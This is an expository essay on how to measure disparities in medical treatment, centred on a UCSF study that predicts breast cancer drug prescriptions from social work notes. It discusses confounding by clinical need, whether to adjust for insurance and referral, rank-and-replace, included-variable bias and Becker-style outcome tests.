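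Weitzen, Lapane and colleagues (2004), in *Weaknesses of goodness-of-fit tests for evaluating propensity score models*, deliberately left a confounder out of a propensity model and found that the usual checks did not reveal the omission. The c-statistic was similar with and without the confounder, and a standard test of fit showed no problem, although the estimates of the drug's effect still had between 1% and 30% residual confounding. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* reports a comparable result for models that leave out an interaction between two variables. In one simulation, the average c-statistic was 0.820 without the interaction and 0.826 with it.

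The same thing happens with real patients. *Utility of automated data-adaptive propensity score method for confounding by indication* (Kumamaru, Jalbert and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,254 Medicare patients who had a narrowed neck artery either cleared in an operation or held open with a stent. At the time, Medicare covered stents only for patients at high surgical risk, and 96.7% of the stent patients were at high risk, compared with 44.5% of those who had the operation.

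A model using insurance claims predicted the choice of procedure with a c-statistic of 0.69. A model using a clinical registry, which recorded surgical risk, reached 0.95. When the researchers combined both sources but left out surgical risk, the c-statistic was 0.80. Including surgical risk raised it to 0.94. Most of the registry's advantage therefore came from surgical risk, which is one part of clinical need.

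The more accurate model was no better at adjusting the comparison of death rates. Randomized trials suggested that the two procedures were about equally safe, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 1.0. Without adjustment, stent patients died at 1.82 times the rate of the others. Adjusting with the 0.69 model lowered this ratio to 1.48, and adjusting with the 0.95 model lowered it to 1.51.

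### How far this applies to social work notes

Epidemiologists ask whether an estimate of a drug's effect is free of confounding, but Sun and colleagues did not estimate any drug's effect. Some of the epidemiologists' advice is the opposite of what Sun and colleagues need. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* recommends leaving out variables that affect only the treatment, because they make the estimate less precise. But a researcher looking for biased decisions hopes to find such variables, such as a patient's housing if it affects whether she gets a drug but not how she will fare.

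The UCSF model is only loosely a propensity model. Epidemiologists prefer to build such models from characteristics recorded before treatment, but the UCSF data include notes written at any time.

The interpretation of the number does carry over. A high value gives no warning that something as important as receptor status is missing.

Whether a high c-statistic is suspicious depends on how treatment ought to be decided. *Propensity score to detect baseline imbalance in cluster randomized trials* uses the c-statistic to look for differences between the groups in a trial. A value well above 0.5 is a warning in that setting, because random allocation should not depend on patients' characteristics. In a clinic, prescriptions should depend on the patient's condition, so any text with traces of that condition ought to predict prescriptions even if every decision is fair.

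Other researchers who work with medical text assume this too. *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records* (2023) starts from the problem that the patients who most need a treatment are the most likely to receive it, and uses text to find comparable patients. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) describes a method that applies language models to two separate pieces of text about each patient to infer proxies for an unrecorded confounder. In *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025), classifiers could predict heart and circulation diagnoses from clinical notes, though imperfectly, and the researchers take this as a sign of "substantial confounding signal".

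When a text predicts treatment, these researchers would think it likely reflects clinical need, while Sun and colleagues see it as evidence of social influence. But nursing notes and heart scan reports are written to record a patient's condition, unlike social workers' notes. The precedent therefore makes the sceptical explanation reasonable but doesn't show that it is right for UCSF.

### Two clinics with the same treatment rate

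Two invented clinics show how loosely the AUROC is tied to bias. Each has 4,000 patients and treats 2,950 of them, or 73.75%.

The first clinic has no bias. Its doctors give the drug to 2,850 of the 3,000 patients who need it (95%) and 100 of the 1,000 who don't (10%). The exceptions have medical reasons unrelated to patients' circumstances. The phrase "ride to chemotherapy" appears in the notes of 30% of patients with need and 70% of those without, since women whose tumours don't respond to the drug more often rely on chemotherapy. It appears in the notes of 925 treated patients (855 with need and 70 without) and 675 untreated patients (45 with need and 630 without).

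Suppose a model gives a lower score to every note with the phrase. It ranks a pair correctly when only the untreated patient has the phrase, and ties count as half. If *u* is the share of untreated patients with the phrase and *t* the share of treated patients with it, the AUROC is

*u*(1 − *t*) + ½[*ut* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *t*)] = ½ + (*u* − *t*)/2.

Here *u* is 675/1,050, or 0.643, and *t* is 925/2,950, or 0.314, so the AUROC is 0.66.

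In the second clinic, every patient has the same need, but 200 of them (5%) live in unstable housing. The doctors treat 100 of these 200, and 2,850 of the other 3,800. The notes reveal exactly who lives in unstable housing, so the model has all the information it could have about the bias.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | none | against 5% of patients |
| What the notes reveal | a phrase loosely linked to need | exactly who is in unstable housing |
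| Found among untreated patients | 64.3% | 9.5% |
| Found among treated patients | 31.4% | 3.4% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The model's score can therefore be high at a fair clinic and low at an unfair one. The bias at the unfair clinic is serious, since patients in unstable housing are a third less likely to get the drug than others with the same need. The score is still low because these patients are a small group and most untreated patients are outside it. A test set of 250 would include only 12 or 13 patients in unstable housing, and researchers could easily dismiss a score of 0.53 as chance.

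Sun and colleagues' cohort table contains a real gap with this pattern. Of the 53 men, 28 (53%) received a targeted drug, compared with 77% of the women. That difference is about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But men made up 4.2% of the untreated patients and 1.5% of the treated ones, and a model given only each patient's sex would have an AUROC of 0.51. The table does not show why the men received these drugs less often. They may have had different tumours, more treatment at other hospitals, or worse care.

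### What "treated" means in the UCSF data

Clinical need could contribute more or less to the UCSF score, depending on which drugs count as targeted therapy. Sun and colleagues took their definition from the National Cancer Institute's fact sheet *Targeted Cancer Therapies*, which the institute revised as new drugs arrived. The archived version from around the start of the study period covers six drugs that act against estrogen. Tamoxifen, toremifene and fulvestrant act on the estrogen receptor, while anastrozole, letrozole and exemestane are aromatase inhibitors, which reduce how much estrogen the body makes.

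By May 2021, *Targeted Cancer Therapies* had 25 entries for breast cancer, still including all six drugs. A later list from the National Cancer Institute also has all six, along with goserelin, another hormone drug. Whichever version Sun and colleagues used, a woman with a prescription for tamoxifen should count as treated.

Two details suggest that they did apply the definition this way. Their example of a drug name to mask is tamoxifen, and the share of patients treated is too high for any other reading. Most of the newer drugs are for advanced disease or for HER2-positive tumours, which are a minority. Those drugs could hardly reach 70% or more of breast cancer patients, but hormone-blocking drugs could, because about four in five breast tumours are hormone receptor-positive.

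It is unknown how many of the treated patients received only a hormone-blocking drug. The article's supplement lists the drug names that the researchers masked, but the list doesn't show how many patients took each drug. The main text and the preprint don't report these counts, or the patients' receptor status, stage or age.

The counts would matter because the institute does not always define targeted therapy the same way. Its current page on targeted therapy for breast cancer puts hormone therapy in a separate category. Under that definition, every woman who took only letrozole would move from the treated group to the untreated group, and a model trained on the new labels would be predicting a different outcome.

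Under the broad definition, the untreated group should contain many women whose tumours lack the relevant receptors. If UCSF's patients had the national mix of tumours, about 250 of the 2,496 would be triple-negative. All the breast cancer drugs in the early fact sheet were for hormone receptor-positive or HER2-positive tumours, so at first no listed drug suited these women. The 2021 list has three drugs for triple-negative disease (atezolizumab, pembrolizumab and sacituzumab govitecan) and two for patients with BRCA mutations.

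If none of the 250 women received a listed drug, they would make up 42% of the 597 untreated patients. A model that identified these women exactly and ranked the other patients at random would have an AUROC of ½ + 0.42/2, or 0.71. The best UCSF model reached 0.721.

This is an upper limit. Some of the 250 probably did receive one of the newer drugs, and a social worker's note is unlikely to reveal a tumour type so precisely. Triple-negative tumours would also leave about 350 untreated patients unexplained, unless such tumours were more common among the women whom clinics referred to social workers. Receptor status alone is therefore unlikely to account for the whole score, but stage, age and other illnesses could explain more of it.

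### Price and age

Sun and colleagues emphasize high drug prices. Palbociclib and trastuzumab are expensive, but tamoxifen, anastrozole and letrozole are cheap generic pills, so an oncologist who withholds tamoxifen is probably not doing so to spare the patient a large bill.

The broad definition can also hide the kind of inequality the researchers were worried about. Doctors often give palbociclib with an aromatase inhibitor such as letrozole. Suppose two women have the same advanced tumour, and one gets both drugs while the other gets only letrozole because her insurer won't pay for palbociclib. Both count as treated, so the model can't learn from the difference between them, however clearly the notes describe the second woman's money problems. This is another reason not to read much into the low score for the finance topic.

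The researchers did not include age, a likely confounder. Widowed patients, who tend to be older, made up 10.2% of the treated group and 6.4% of the untreated group, a difference of nearly three standard errors. A likely reason is that older women more often have hormone receptor-positive tumours.

Older women also have more options among the listed drugs. Doctors use aromatase inhibitors mostly after menopause, because the ovaries of younger women can make enough of the enzyme aromatase to override the drug. A woman past menopause who cannot tolerate tamoxifen can try three other pills, and she counts as treated if she is prescribed any of them.

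Widowhood alone would give an AUROC of only 0.52, but social work notes contain many other hints about age. One patient worries about who will collect her children from school or whether she will still be able to have a baby, and another mentions her pension and her grandchildren. A language model can combine such hints into a fair guess at a patient's age, even if no note states it. These hints are all about social circumstances, and a keyword analysis would classify most of them as "family".

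### What a prescription record leaves out

A patient labelled as untreated may have declined the drug or received it at another hospital. Treatment elsewhere can create a misleading link between social circumstances and lack of treatment. If many women who live far from San Francisco have surgery at UCSF and get their tamoxifen from a local oncologist, the model will learn to associate notes about travel and lodging with no treatment, even though these women received the right drug.

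The opposite error occurs when a patient never takes a drug that her doctor ordered. Liang, Suresh and Chen (2025), in *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models*, measured this among 3,623 UCSF patients with high blood pressure. They gave a language model the prescription from one visit and the doctor's notes from the next, and asked whether the patient had followed the treatment. On 100 pairs of visits that physicians had also assessed, its answers were right 92% of the time.

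By this measure, 786 patients (21.7%) had not taken their medicine as prescribed. About two-thirds of these had missed it, and 30% had taken a different dose. Side effects accounted for about 60% of the reasons the researchers could group. Other patients had forgotten, run out, or never picked up the pills. The true rate may be higher, because patients do not tell their doctors everything. It may also differ for breast cancer, where patients could be more motivated but hormone-blocking pills have side effects of their own.

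How much these errors matter depends on the claim. If the claim is that oncologists make biased decisions, untaken pills don't matter, because the prescription records what the doctor did, but refusals matter a great deal, because the doctor may have made the same offer to everyone. If the claim is that some patients go without treatment they need, untaken pills matter too, and prescription records may understate the problem. Liang and colleagues found non-adherence in 27% of Black patients, 20% of White patients and 22% of Asian patients, a difference that a study based on prescriptions alone would miss.

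### Why confounding does not show that decisions were fair

The sceptical argument shows only that clinical need could explain the UCSF score, though the make-up of the label makes this explanation quite plausible. It provides no evidence that the oncologists were fair. In *Survey of health care providers on social determinants of health*, Gary, Krueger and colleagues asked American clinicians who treat metastatic breast cancer about how social circumstances affect their choices, because "little is known" about this.

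Confounding and bias can also occur together. Suppose that in the first invented clinic, 5% of the patients who need the drug live in unstable housing, the doctors now treat only half of them, and the phrase about chemotherapy is no more or less common in their notes. The AUROC of a model that uses the phrase then falls slightly, from 0.66 to 0.65, even though the clinic has become unfair. A sceptic who attributes the whole score to clinical need would be correct, but would be wrong to conclude that the clinic is fair.

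Someone who suspects unequal treatment can therefore reply that confounding is also a hypothesis, and that the sceptic has to test it. If the model is picking up receptor status, its scores should differ between women with receptor-positive and receptor-negative tumours, and it should lose much of its accuracy among women whose tumours have the same receptor status. If it is picking up age, it should lose much of its accuracy among women of similar ages. These tests are practical because laboratories routinely record receptor status and every hospital records its patients' ages.

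## The case that insurance and referral belong to the disparity

The sceptics' tests compare women with the same receptor status or similar ages. Hardly anyone would object, because both help determine which drugs suit a patient. Holding insurance fixed is more contentious. A cautious analyst might do so, because insurance affects who gets a drug and social workers write about it. Many health services researchers think this would be a mistake, because worse insurance may be why poorer women go without a drug.

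### What adjusting for insurance does to a gap

Suppose two groups of patients have the same clinical need for a drug, but private insurance is more common in group A than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with private insurance | 80% | 40% |
| Treatment rate with private insurance | 90% | 90% |
| Treatment rate without it | 60% | 60% |
| Overall treatment rate | 84% | 72% |

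The overall rate in group A is (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 60%), or 84%. In group B it is (0.4 × 90%) + (0.6 × 60%), or 72%, which leaves a gap of 12 percentage points. An analyst who adjusts for insurance compares privately insured patients only with each other, and all other patients only with each other. Groups A and B have the same rate within each of these comparisons, so the adjusted gap is zero.

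Both figures are correct. Patients in group B get the drug 12 percentage points less often than patients in group A, though they need it just as much. Among patients with the same insurance, group makes no difference to who gets the drug, so the adjusted gap is zero. A doctor accused of favouring group A could fairly cite that zero, though a woman in group B who is going without the drug could fairly call it irrelevant. If doctors did favour group A by treating 5 percentage points fewer of group B's patients whatever their insurance, the overall gap would be 17 points and the adjusted gap would be 5.

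The same choice affects how to interpret a prediction model's accuracy. With 100 patients in each group of the original example, 32 of the 44 untreated patients lack private insurance, compared with 48 of the 156 treated ones. A model that learned only who had private insurance from the notes would have an AUROC of 0.71 overall, but 0.5 among patients with the same type of insurance. An analyst who regarded insurance as a confounder would dismiss the 0.71, even though it does not reflect any difference in clinical need.

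### Two versions of one definition

Researchers who don't want to adjust for insurance usually cite *Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report from the US Institute of Medicine, in support. The report's committee counted a racial or ethnic gap in the quality of care as a disparity only if it did not arise from "access-related factors", from patients' clinical needs or preferences, or from how well the treatment suited them.

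Read literally, this definition supports the other side. Insurance is an access-related factor, so a difference that arises from insurance is not a disparity. The committee drew the line there because Congress had asked it in 1999 to assess differences that known factors such as ability to pay and insurance coverage did not explain. But the committee called the separation "artificial" and wrote that access-related factors were likely the most significant barriers to equitable care.

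McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) restated the definition when they put it into practice. They defined a disparity as a difference in treatment *or access* that differences in health status or preferences do not justify, and so dropped the exclusion of access-related factors. Later researchers often call this version the Institute of Medicine definition, so a study presented as following the institute may well count differences that the 2003 committee excluded.

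The disagreement is moral, so more data would not settle it. In *The Target Study*, Jackson, Hsu and colleagues (2022) call a factor "allowable" if moral arguments support using it to decide who gets care. A study of disparity should compare groups that are alike on the allowable factors and leave all other differences in place. According to *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019), the allowable factors for medical care typically include clinical status, history and presentation, and researchers often treat all others as non-allowable. Someone who thinks it is fair for patients who buy cheaper insurance to get less care would count insurance as allowable too.

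The institute's successors have moved towards the broader view. The National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024) quotes the 2003 definition but mostly replaces "disparities" with "inequities", to stress that the differences are avoidable, unjust and partly produced by social and economic conditions. The new committee's task covered access to care and its use as well as quality. The report also identifies the lack of universal, stable health insurance as the core of the access problem. In 2022, 20.9% of Hispanic people under 65 were uninsured, compared with 10.4% of Black people and 6.4% of White people. But the new term does not specify which variables a statistical analysis should adjust for, so researchers still rely on methods like the one McGuire and colleagues developed.

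### Rank-and-replace

To leave income out of the adjustment, McGuire and colleagues keep it in the regression but do not make the groups equal on it. If the regression omitted income, the estimated effect of illness would absorb some of the effect of poverty, because poorer people also tend to be sicker. Adjusting for illness would then remove part of the disparity.

Their method has become known as rank-and-replace. *Rank and Replace method of adjustment for racial disparities*, the documentation for a piece of statistical software, describes the central swap. The whole procedure runs roughly as follows:

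1. Fit a model that predicts treatment from health status, race and social factors such as income, using everyone's real data.
2. Combine each patient's health measures into a single index, and rank the patients by it separately within each racial group.
3. Give each minority patient the health status of the White patient at the same rank. The sickest minority patient gets the health of the sickest White patient, and so on down the list, while each keeps her own income and insurance.
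4. Use the model to predict treatment for the minority patients with their new health status, and compare the average with that of the White patients.

Matching by rank preserves the order of the patients. If the sickest minority patients are also the poorest, they still are after the swap.

An example with four invented patients in each group shows what the method can reveal. Suppose a patient's chance of treatment is 10% times their severity score, plus 20 percentage points if they have private insurance. All four patients in group A have private insurance, but only two in group B do.

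| Rank by severity | Group A: severity and chance | Group B: severity and insurance | Group B: chance | Group B: chance with A's severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 40% | 3, private | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 3, 50% | 4, other | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 4, 60% | 5, private | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 5, 70% | 6, other | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 55% | | 55% | 45% |

The two groups have the same treatment rate, so a simple comparison shows no disparity. But group B is sicker and ought to have a higher rate. If its patients had group A's severity, their average chance of treatment would fall to 45%, a disparity of 10 points. A regression that adjusts for both severity and insurance would show no effect of group membership, because insurance accounts for the whole disparity.

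McGuire and colleagues applied their method to outpatient mental health care, using a national survey that reinterviewed 9,585 people in 1997 and 1998. They found significant disparities between White respondents and both Black and Latino respondents. Their estimates were larger than those from other methods because they included the effects of mediators such as income. *Comparing Methods of Racial and Ethnic Disparities Measurement across Different Settings* (Lê Cook, McGuire and Lock, 2010) found the same pattern in spending on mental health care from 2002 to 2006. Rank-and-replace and a method based on propensity scores gave similar results, and both showed larger disparities than the effect of race that remained in a regression after adjusting for other variables.

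However, the method depends on a good measure of need. If the health index omits something as important as receptor status, the swap leaves that difference in place and the disparity estimate includes it. In step 4, the model must also predict treatment for combinations of health and income that may be rare among real patients.

### How much the definition changes the answer

Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, compares the rival definitions on the same 920 Black and 4,460 White patients in intensive care. The outcome is whether they had a right heart catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to measure its pressures. Choi treats lower use among Black patients as a possible disparity because doctors at the time believed the procedure helped patients, although the original study of these data found otherwise.

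Some of Choi's estimates adjust for 27 measures of health and for education and income, while others adjust for health alone. One of the health-only estimates uses a technique Choi calls deweighting. It first weights patients so that the racial groups match on all these measures, then partly undoes the weights so that each group has its own levels of education and income again. The table shows estimates for a population like the Black patients. Negative numbers mean that Black patients had the procedure less often than White patients.

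| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.86 | −5.25 to 1.59 |
| Health, education and income | +1.51 | −2.28 to 5.30 |
| The same, with a separate model for each social group | +0.64 | −3.13 to 4.41 |
| Health only | −0.14 | −3.76 to 3.47 |
| Health only, by deweighting | −0.35 | −4.12 to 3.41 |

Adjusting for education and income reverses the sign, and Black patients appear to get the procedure slightly more often. Choi interprets this as over-adjustment. The result illustrates how over-adjustment can occur but is weak evidence that it occurred here, since every range includes zero. The technique also affects the estimate about as much as the definition does. The two estimates that adjust for everything are 0.87 points apart, while the deweighting estimate is 0.99 points from the nearer of them. When Choi estimated the gap for all patients together,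 the two health-only methods gave −0.03 and −2.44.

Neither of Choi's lists includes insurance. About 55% of the White patients had private insurance, compared with 31% of the Black patients, so a version of the analysis that held insurance fixed might have produced yet another result.

### Included-variable bias

Researchers usually worry about omitted-variable bias, which arises when an analysis leaves out a relevant variable, such as receptor status. The legal scholar Ian Ayres called the opposite error included-variable bias. It arises when an analysis controls for a variable that is itself part of the inequality. Ayres discussed it in a 2005 article on organ transplants, with an example from employment law.

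The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the rule unlawful whatever the company's motive. Ayres points out that a regression controlling for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap. The company could then have cited the smaller gap as evidence that it treated everyone alike, even though its own rule had caused part of the disparity.

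A clinic could do something similar without meaning to. Suppose it posts hormone-blocking pills to patients and therefore prescribes them only to women with a fixed address. An analysis that controls for having an address will show no difference in treatment between homeless women and other women without an address.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a method called risk-adjusted regression to avoid both errors. It uses every available variable to estimate how well founded a decision would be, then controls only for that estimate. They tested it on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon, so the relevant quantity is μ, the probability that a frisk would find one.

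The researchers first estimated μ for each person from everything recorded before the frisk, including race. They then fitted a model of the form

log-odds of a frisk = θ(group) + *g*(μ),

where *g* is a flexible curve and θ measures how much more often officers frisk one group than another at the same risk. Finally, they checked how far an unrecorded factor could change the answer.

Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for White people. In an ordinary regression that controlled for every recorded variable, the ratio fell to about 1.2. When the researchers controlled only for the estimated risk that a person had a weapon, it rose to about 2. The ordinary regression had adjusted for variables such as "furtive movements", which officers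 recorded more often for some groups than others but which predicted weapons poorly.

To use this method in breast cancer, a researcher would replace the risk of a weapon with the expected benefit of a drug. Benefit is harder to estimate because many women stay well without tamoxifen, whereas officers cannot find a weapon without a frisk. The researcher would therefore have to estimate how each patient would do with and without the drug. The check for unrecorded factors would also be less reassuring. Jung and colleagues' conclusion held when they assumed a factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, but receptor status changes the odds of getting tamoxifen by far more than that.

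Adjusting for expected benefit also raises a moral difficulty. If women in unstable housing find it harder to keep up with daily pills, the drug's expected benefit for them is lower, and under risk-adjusted regression, prescribing it to them less often would count as justified to that extent. Researchers who accept only clinical factors as justification would call that difference a disparity and would want the clinic to help the women take the pills.

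### Referral

Referral to a specialist is harder to classify than insurance, because it can reflect either need or access. A family doctor may send a woman to a cancer centre because her disease is unusually aggressive. Another woman may get there because she lives nearby, has a plan that covers the centre, or knew to ask.

Suppose two groups of 100 women have the same need, but 90 women in group A and 60 in group B get a referral. Oncologists prescribe the drug to 90% of the women they see in each group. The treatment rates are 81% and 54%, a gap of 27 points. An analyst who adjusts for referral will report no gap. If the 90 women referred from group A had been sicker than the rest, the same adjustment would have been a crude but reasonable way to allow for need.

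Where possible, it is better to adjust for severity and not for referral. Researchers can then check whether women with the same stage and tumour type were equally likely to be referred. If the records don't include severity, referral reflects both severity and unequal treatment, and no choice of adjustments can separate the two.

Jackson and colleagues note that a study's entry criteria in effect count as allowable, because everyone in the study has met them. A study that uses a hospital's own records may therefore already treat differences in who reaches the hospital as allowable. In the example, a database from the cancer centre would contain 90 women from group A and 60 from group B, with a treatment rate of 90% in each group, but would omit the other 50 women. For the same reason, the UCSF data cannot show whether social circumstances kept other women from reaching the hospital.

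### Refusal and mistrust

Every version of the definition makes an exception for patients' preferences. If a woman understands what tamoxifen would do for her and declines it because she cannot bear the side effects, her lack of a prescription is not a disparity.

But in a footnote to *Unequal Treatment*, the 2003 committee limits preferences to choices based on "a full and accurate understanding of treatment options", so not every refusal counts as one. It adds that this understanding depends on how clinicians communicate, which may vary with the race and culture of the clinician and the patient. Choices based on poor understanding may therefore be a source of disparity.

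Whether refusals were informed can change the size of the disparity a great deal. Suppose doctors offer a drug to 90 of 100 women in each of two groups with equal need, and 5 women in group A and 20 in group B decline. The treatment rates are 85% and 70%. If all the refusals were informed, none of the 15-point gap is a disparity. If 12 of the women in group B declined only because they had no interpreter and misunderstood the offer, 12 of the 15 points are a disparity.

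Mistrust is an even harder case. A woman may understand the drug and refuse it because the hospital treated her mother badly. Her choice meets the committee's test, since she is not mistaken about her options. But counting it as a mere preference would excuse present treatment rates that result partly from the hospital's past misconduct. One could argue that her refusal is legitimate but the gap is still a concern, because the hospital has a duty to win back her trust. Prescription records cannot help here, since they do not show why a patient went without a drug.

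### The case for holding insurance fixed

The strongest argument for adjusting for insurance comes from people who want to know how doctors treat patients. In the example with equal need, the oncologists treated patients with the same insurance alike. A study that reported the 12-point gap as evidence of biased oncologists would be wrong, and a hospital that responded with bias training would be wasting money. *Quality of Follow-Up After Hospitalization for Mental Illness* notes that researchers can take the independent effect of race in a regression as a proxy for discrimination, which is only one part of a disparity. To measure that part, researchers have to separate it from the effects of insurers' rules.

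A simulation by Jung and colleagues supports this. They created artificial police stops in which race had no direct influence on the decision to frisk. A regression that controlled for everything correctly found almost no differential treatment by race, but it missed the unjustified impact. At equal risk, Black people had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked and Hispanic people 1.7 times, because the simulated officers relied on cues that were poor guides to risk.

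Jackson and colleagues make the same distinction, starting from discrimination. One can define discrimination by imagining that the social group a doctor perceives each patient to belong to were randomly assigned. This would isolate the doctor's reaction, but it would also make the groups alike in income and insurance, so Jackson and colleagues consider the result an over-adjusted measure of disparity.

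Even for a claim about doctors, holding insurance fixed can remove part of the disparity they cause. An oncologist who assumes that public insurance will not cover an expensive drug may never suggest it to a woman with that insurance. If the assumption is wrong, the oncologist is responsible for the omission, but comparing patients with the same insurance conceals it. This matters for the UCSF data because an order was enough for a patient to count as treated, so a later refusal by the insurer would not have changed her label. Insurance could have affected the label by changing what doctors ordered or by leading patients to get their drugs elsewhere.

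Researchers can report estimates both with and without adjustment for insurance, so that readers can use whichever fits their question. *Payments to Physician Practices and Incentives to Serve Different Racial and Ethnic Groups*, a study of how much American doctors earn from treating different patients, adjusts its main estimates for the content of the visit, the place and the year, but not for insurance. It also gives estimates that do adjust for insurance.

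### Clinician, hospital or health system

The right list of adjustments depends on whose conduct the claim is about.

| The claim concerns | Hold fixed | Leave free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician's decisions | Need, informed preferences, insurers' actual rules, and which patients reach the clinician | How the clinician responds to patients' circumstances |
| A hospital's care | Need, informed preferences, and the insurance patients arrive with | Interpreters, appointments, internal referrals and the choice of clinician |
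| A health system | Need and informed preferences | Insurance, referral and the choice of hospital |

The eligible population changes along with the list. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a study can define who is eligible at the level of a clinician, a clinic or a health system, depending on whose decisions it is meant to inform. The boundaries are not always clear. If a hospital turns away patients with public insurance, insurance is part of the hospital's own conduct, so a study of that hospital should not hold insurance fixed.

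The same care can produce different findings at different levels of analysis. Choi cites a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compared outcomes for Black and White patients after emergency surgery. Adjusting for the hospital, in addition to the patients' characteristics, substantially reduced the racial difference. That is reassuring about individual surgeons, but it suggests that a large part of the problem in the health system lies in which hospitals treat which patients.

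Sun and colleagues attribute disparities in treatment to social determinants of health, a claim that fits a health system better than an individual doctor. If the claim is about a health system, they were right not to adjust for insurance. But their patients had all reached the same hospital, so the data are better suited to a claim about UCSF than to one about the wider system. Clinical need must also be the same under all three lists, and the study doesn't measure it.

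## The case for judging decisions by outcomes and experiments

The arguments so far all rest on comparing prescriptions with other prescriptions, and differ only in which patients to compare. Critics of the whole approach object that the label the model predicts is the oncologist's decision. A model that predicted every UCSF prescription correctly would reproduce both sound and unfair decisions, and its accuracy would not show which were which.

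These critics want evidence beyond the treatment decisions themselves. One source is patients' later outcomes, which can reveal whether doctors applied a higher threshold for treating one group. The other is an experiment in which doctors assess the same case attributed to different patients.

### Why treatment rates are ambiguous

Chandra and Staiger (2010) formalize the objection in *Identifying Provider Prejudice in Healthcare*. They assume that a doctor treats a patient when the expected benefit exceeds some minimum. Belonging to a group can then affect treatment either because its members benefit more or less than other patients or because doctors set a different minimum for them. If *b* is the difference in benefit between group B and group A, and *t* is the difference in the minimum, the gap in treatment depends only on *b* − *t*.

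Suppose doctors measure benefit in months of life:

| Situation | *b* | *t* | *b* − *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B gains one month less, and the minimum is the same | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Group B gains the same, but doctors require an extra month | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Group B gains two months more, but doctors require two extra months | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first two situations produce the same shortfall in treatment, but doctors apply a double standard only in the one where they require the extra month. When group B gains two months more and doctors require two months more, treatment rates are equal, so comparing them doesn't reveal the double standard.

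Adjusting for clinical need can still be useful. If the records captured everything that determines benefit, patients with the same records would have the same expected benefit, and any remaining gap would reflect a difference in the minimum. Researchers can also check prescriptions against trial evidence on which tumours respond to hormone-blocking drugs, but that evidence comes from patients' outcomes and could not have been derived from past prescriptions, however many there were.

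### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test as a way to detect a double standard without knowing everything the decision-maker knew. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain it with bank loans in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. If a bank lends to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally safe, those who get loans will repay more often than other borrowers. The test therefore compares repayment rates across groups rather than approval rates.

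In Chandra and Staiger's medical version, doctors might recommend a treatment to most patients if it adds at least three months of life, but to minority patients only if it adds at least five. Minority patients who got the treatment would then tend to benefit more than other treated patients. The effect would be the same if the doctors were not hostile but mistook a five-month benefit for a three-month one whenever the patient was Black.

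But an average can mislead. Suppose doctors give a drug to every patient in groups A and B who has at least a 20% chance of benefiting. In group A, half the treated patients have a 25% chance and half have a 90% chance. In group B, half have a 25% chance and half have a 50% chance. The drug will help 57.5% of the treated patients in group A and 37.5% of those in group B. Someone using an outcome test would conclude that doctors hold group A to a higher standard, although the rule is the same for both groups.

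Becker's reasoning concerns patients at the margin, whom doctors only just decided to treat. In this example they have a 25% chance in both groups. The averages differ because they also include patients well above the minimum. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The test can also hide real bias. If the doctors raise the minimum for group B to 40%, they stop treating its patients with a 25% chance, and the average among those they still treat rises to 50%. That is below group A's 57.5%, so the test continues to suggest bias against group A, even though the minimum for group B is now twice as high as for group A.

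*Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) considers the share of COVID-19 tests that were positive. A higher share among Black patients might mean that doctors tested them only when they were more obviously ill. But infection rates were much higher in Black populations than in White ones, which could raise the share even if doctors tested everyone by the same rule.

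### Heart attacks

Chandra and Staiger's solution is to compare treated patients who had the same chance of getting the treatment. Let *I* measure how far a patient's recorded characteristics place her expected benefit above or below the minimum for her group. In their model, the average benefit among treated patients with a given *I* is

minimum for the group + *g*(*I*),

where *g* is the same function for everyone. If two groups of treated patients have the same *I* but one benefits more, that group must have faced a higher minimum. Researchers can estimate *I* from the treatment decisions, so a propensity model is useful here after all, as a way of choosing whom to compare.

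They applied this to heart attacks, using detailed medical charts that a project had collected for more than 200,000 patients in 1994 and 1995. The treatment was reperfusion (reopening the blocked artery) within 12 hours. In over 90% of cases, doctors did this with clot-dissolving drugs.

Women were 4.5 percentage points less likely than men to get the treatment, and Black patients were 6.1 points less likely than White patients. Adjusting for the clinical details in the charts eliminated the gap between women and men but not the gap between Black and White patients. Many researchers would have stopped the analysis there and reported a racial disparity.

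The outcomes, however, showed no sign of the larger benefit for women and Black patients that prejudice should have produced. Reperfusion raised men's chance of surviving 30 days by 3.4 percentage points. The benefit was 1.4 points smaller for women than for men, and 2.6 points smaller for Black patients than for White patients. When the researchers weighted the groups to have the same propensity for treatment, these differences shrank and chance could explain them.

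Chandra and Staiger had good reasons to trust their estimates of benefit. They estimated that reperfusion raised 30-day survival by 1.9 percentage points across men and women, the same as the reduction in 35-day mortality across nine randomized trials. The benefit also rose with the propensity for treatment, as it should if doctors were choosing the patients who would gain most.

The test requires unrecorded factors to vary about equally in both groups. If doctors examined women less carefully, they would be worse at picking out the women who would benefit most. Treated women would then benefit less on average, which would look like prejudice against men. In that case, benefit should also rise less steeply with propensity among women, but it rose more steeply.

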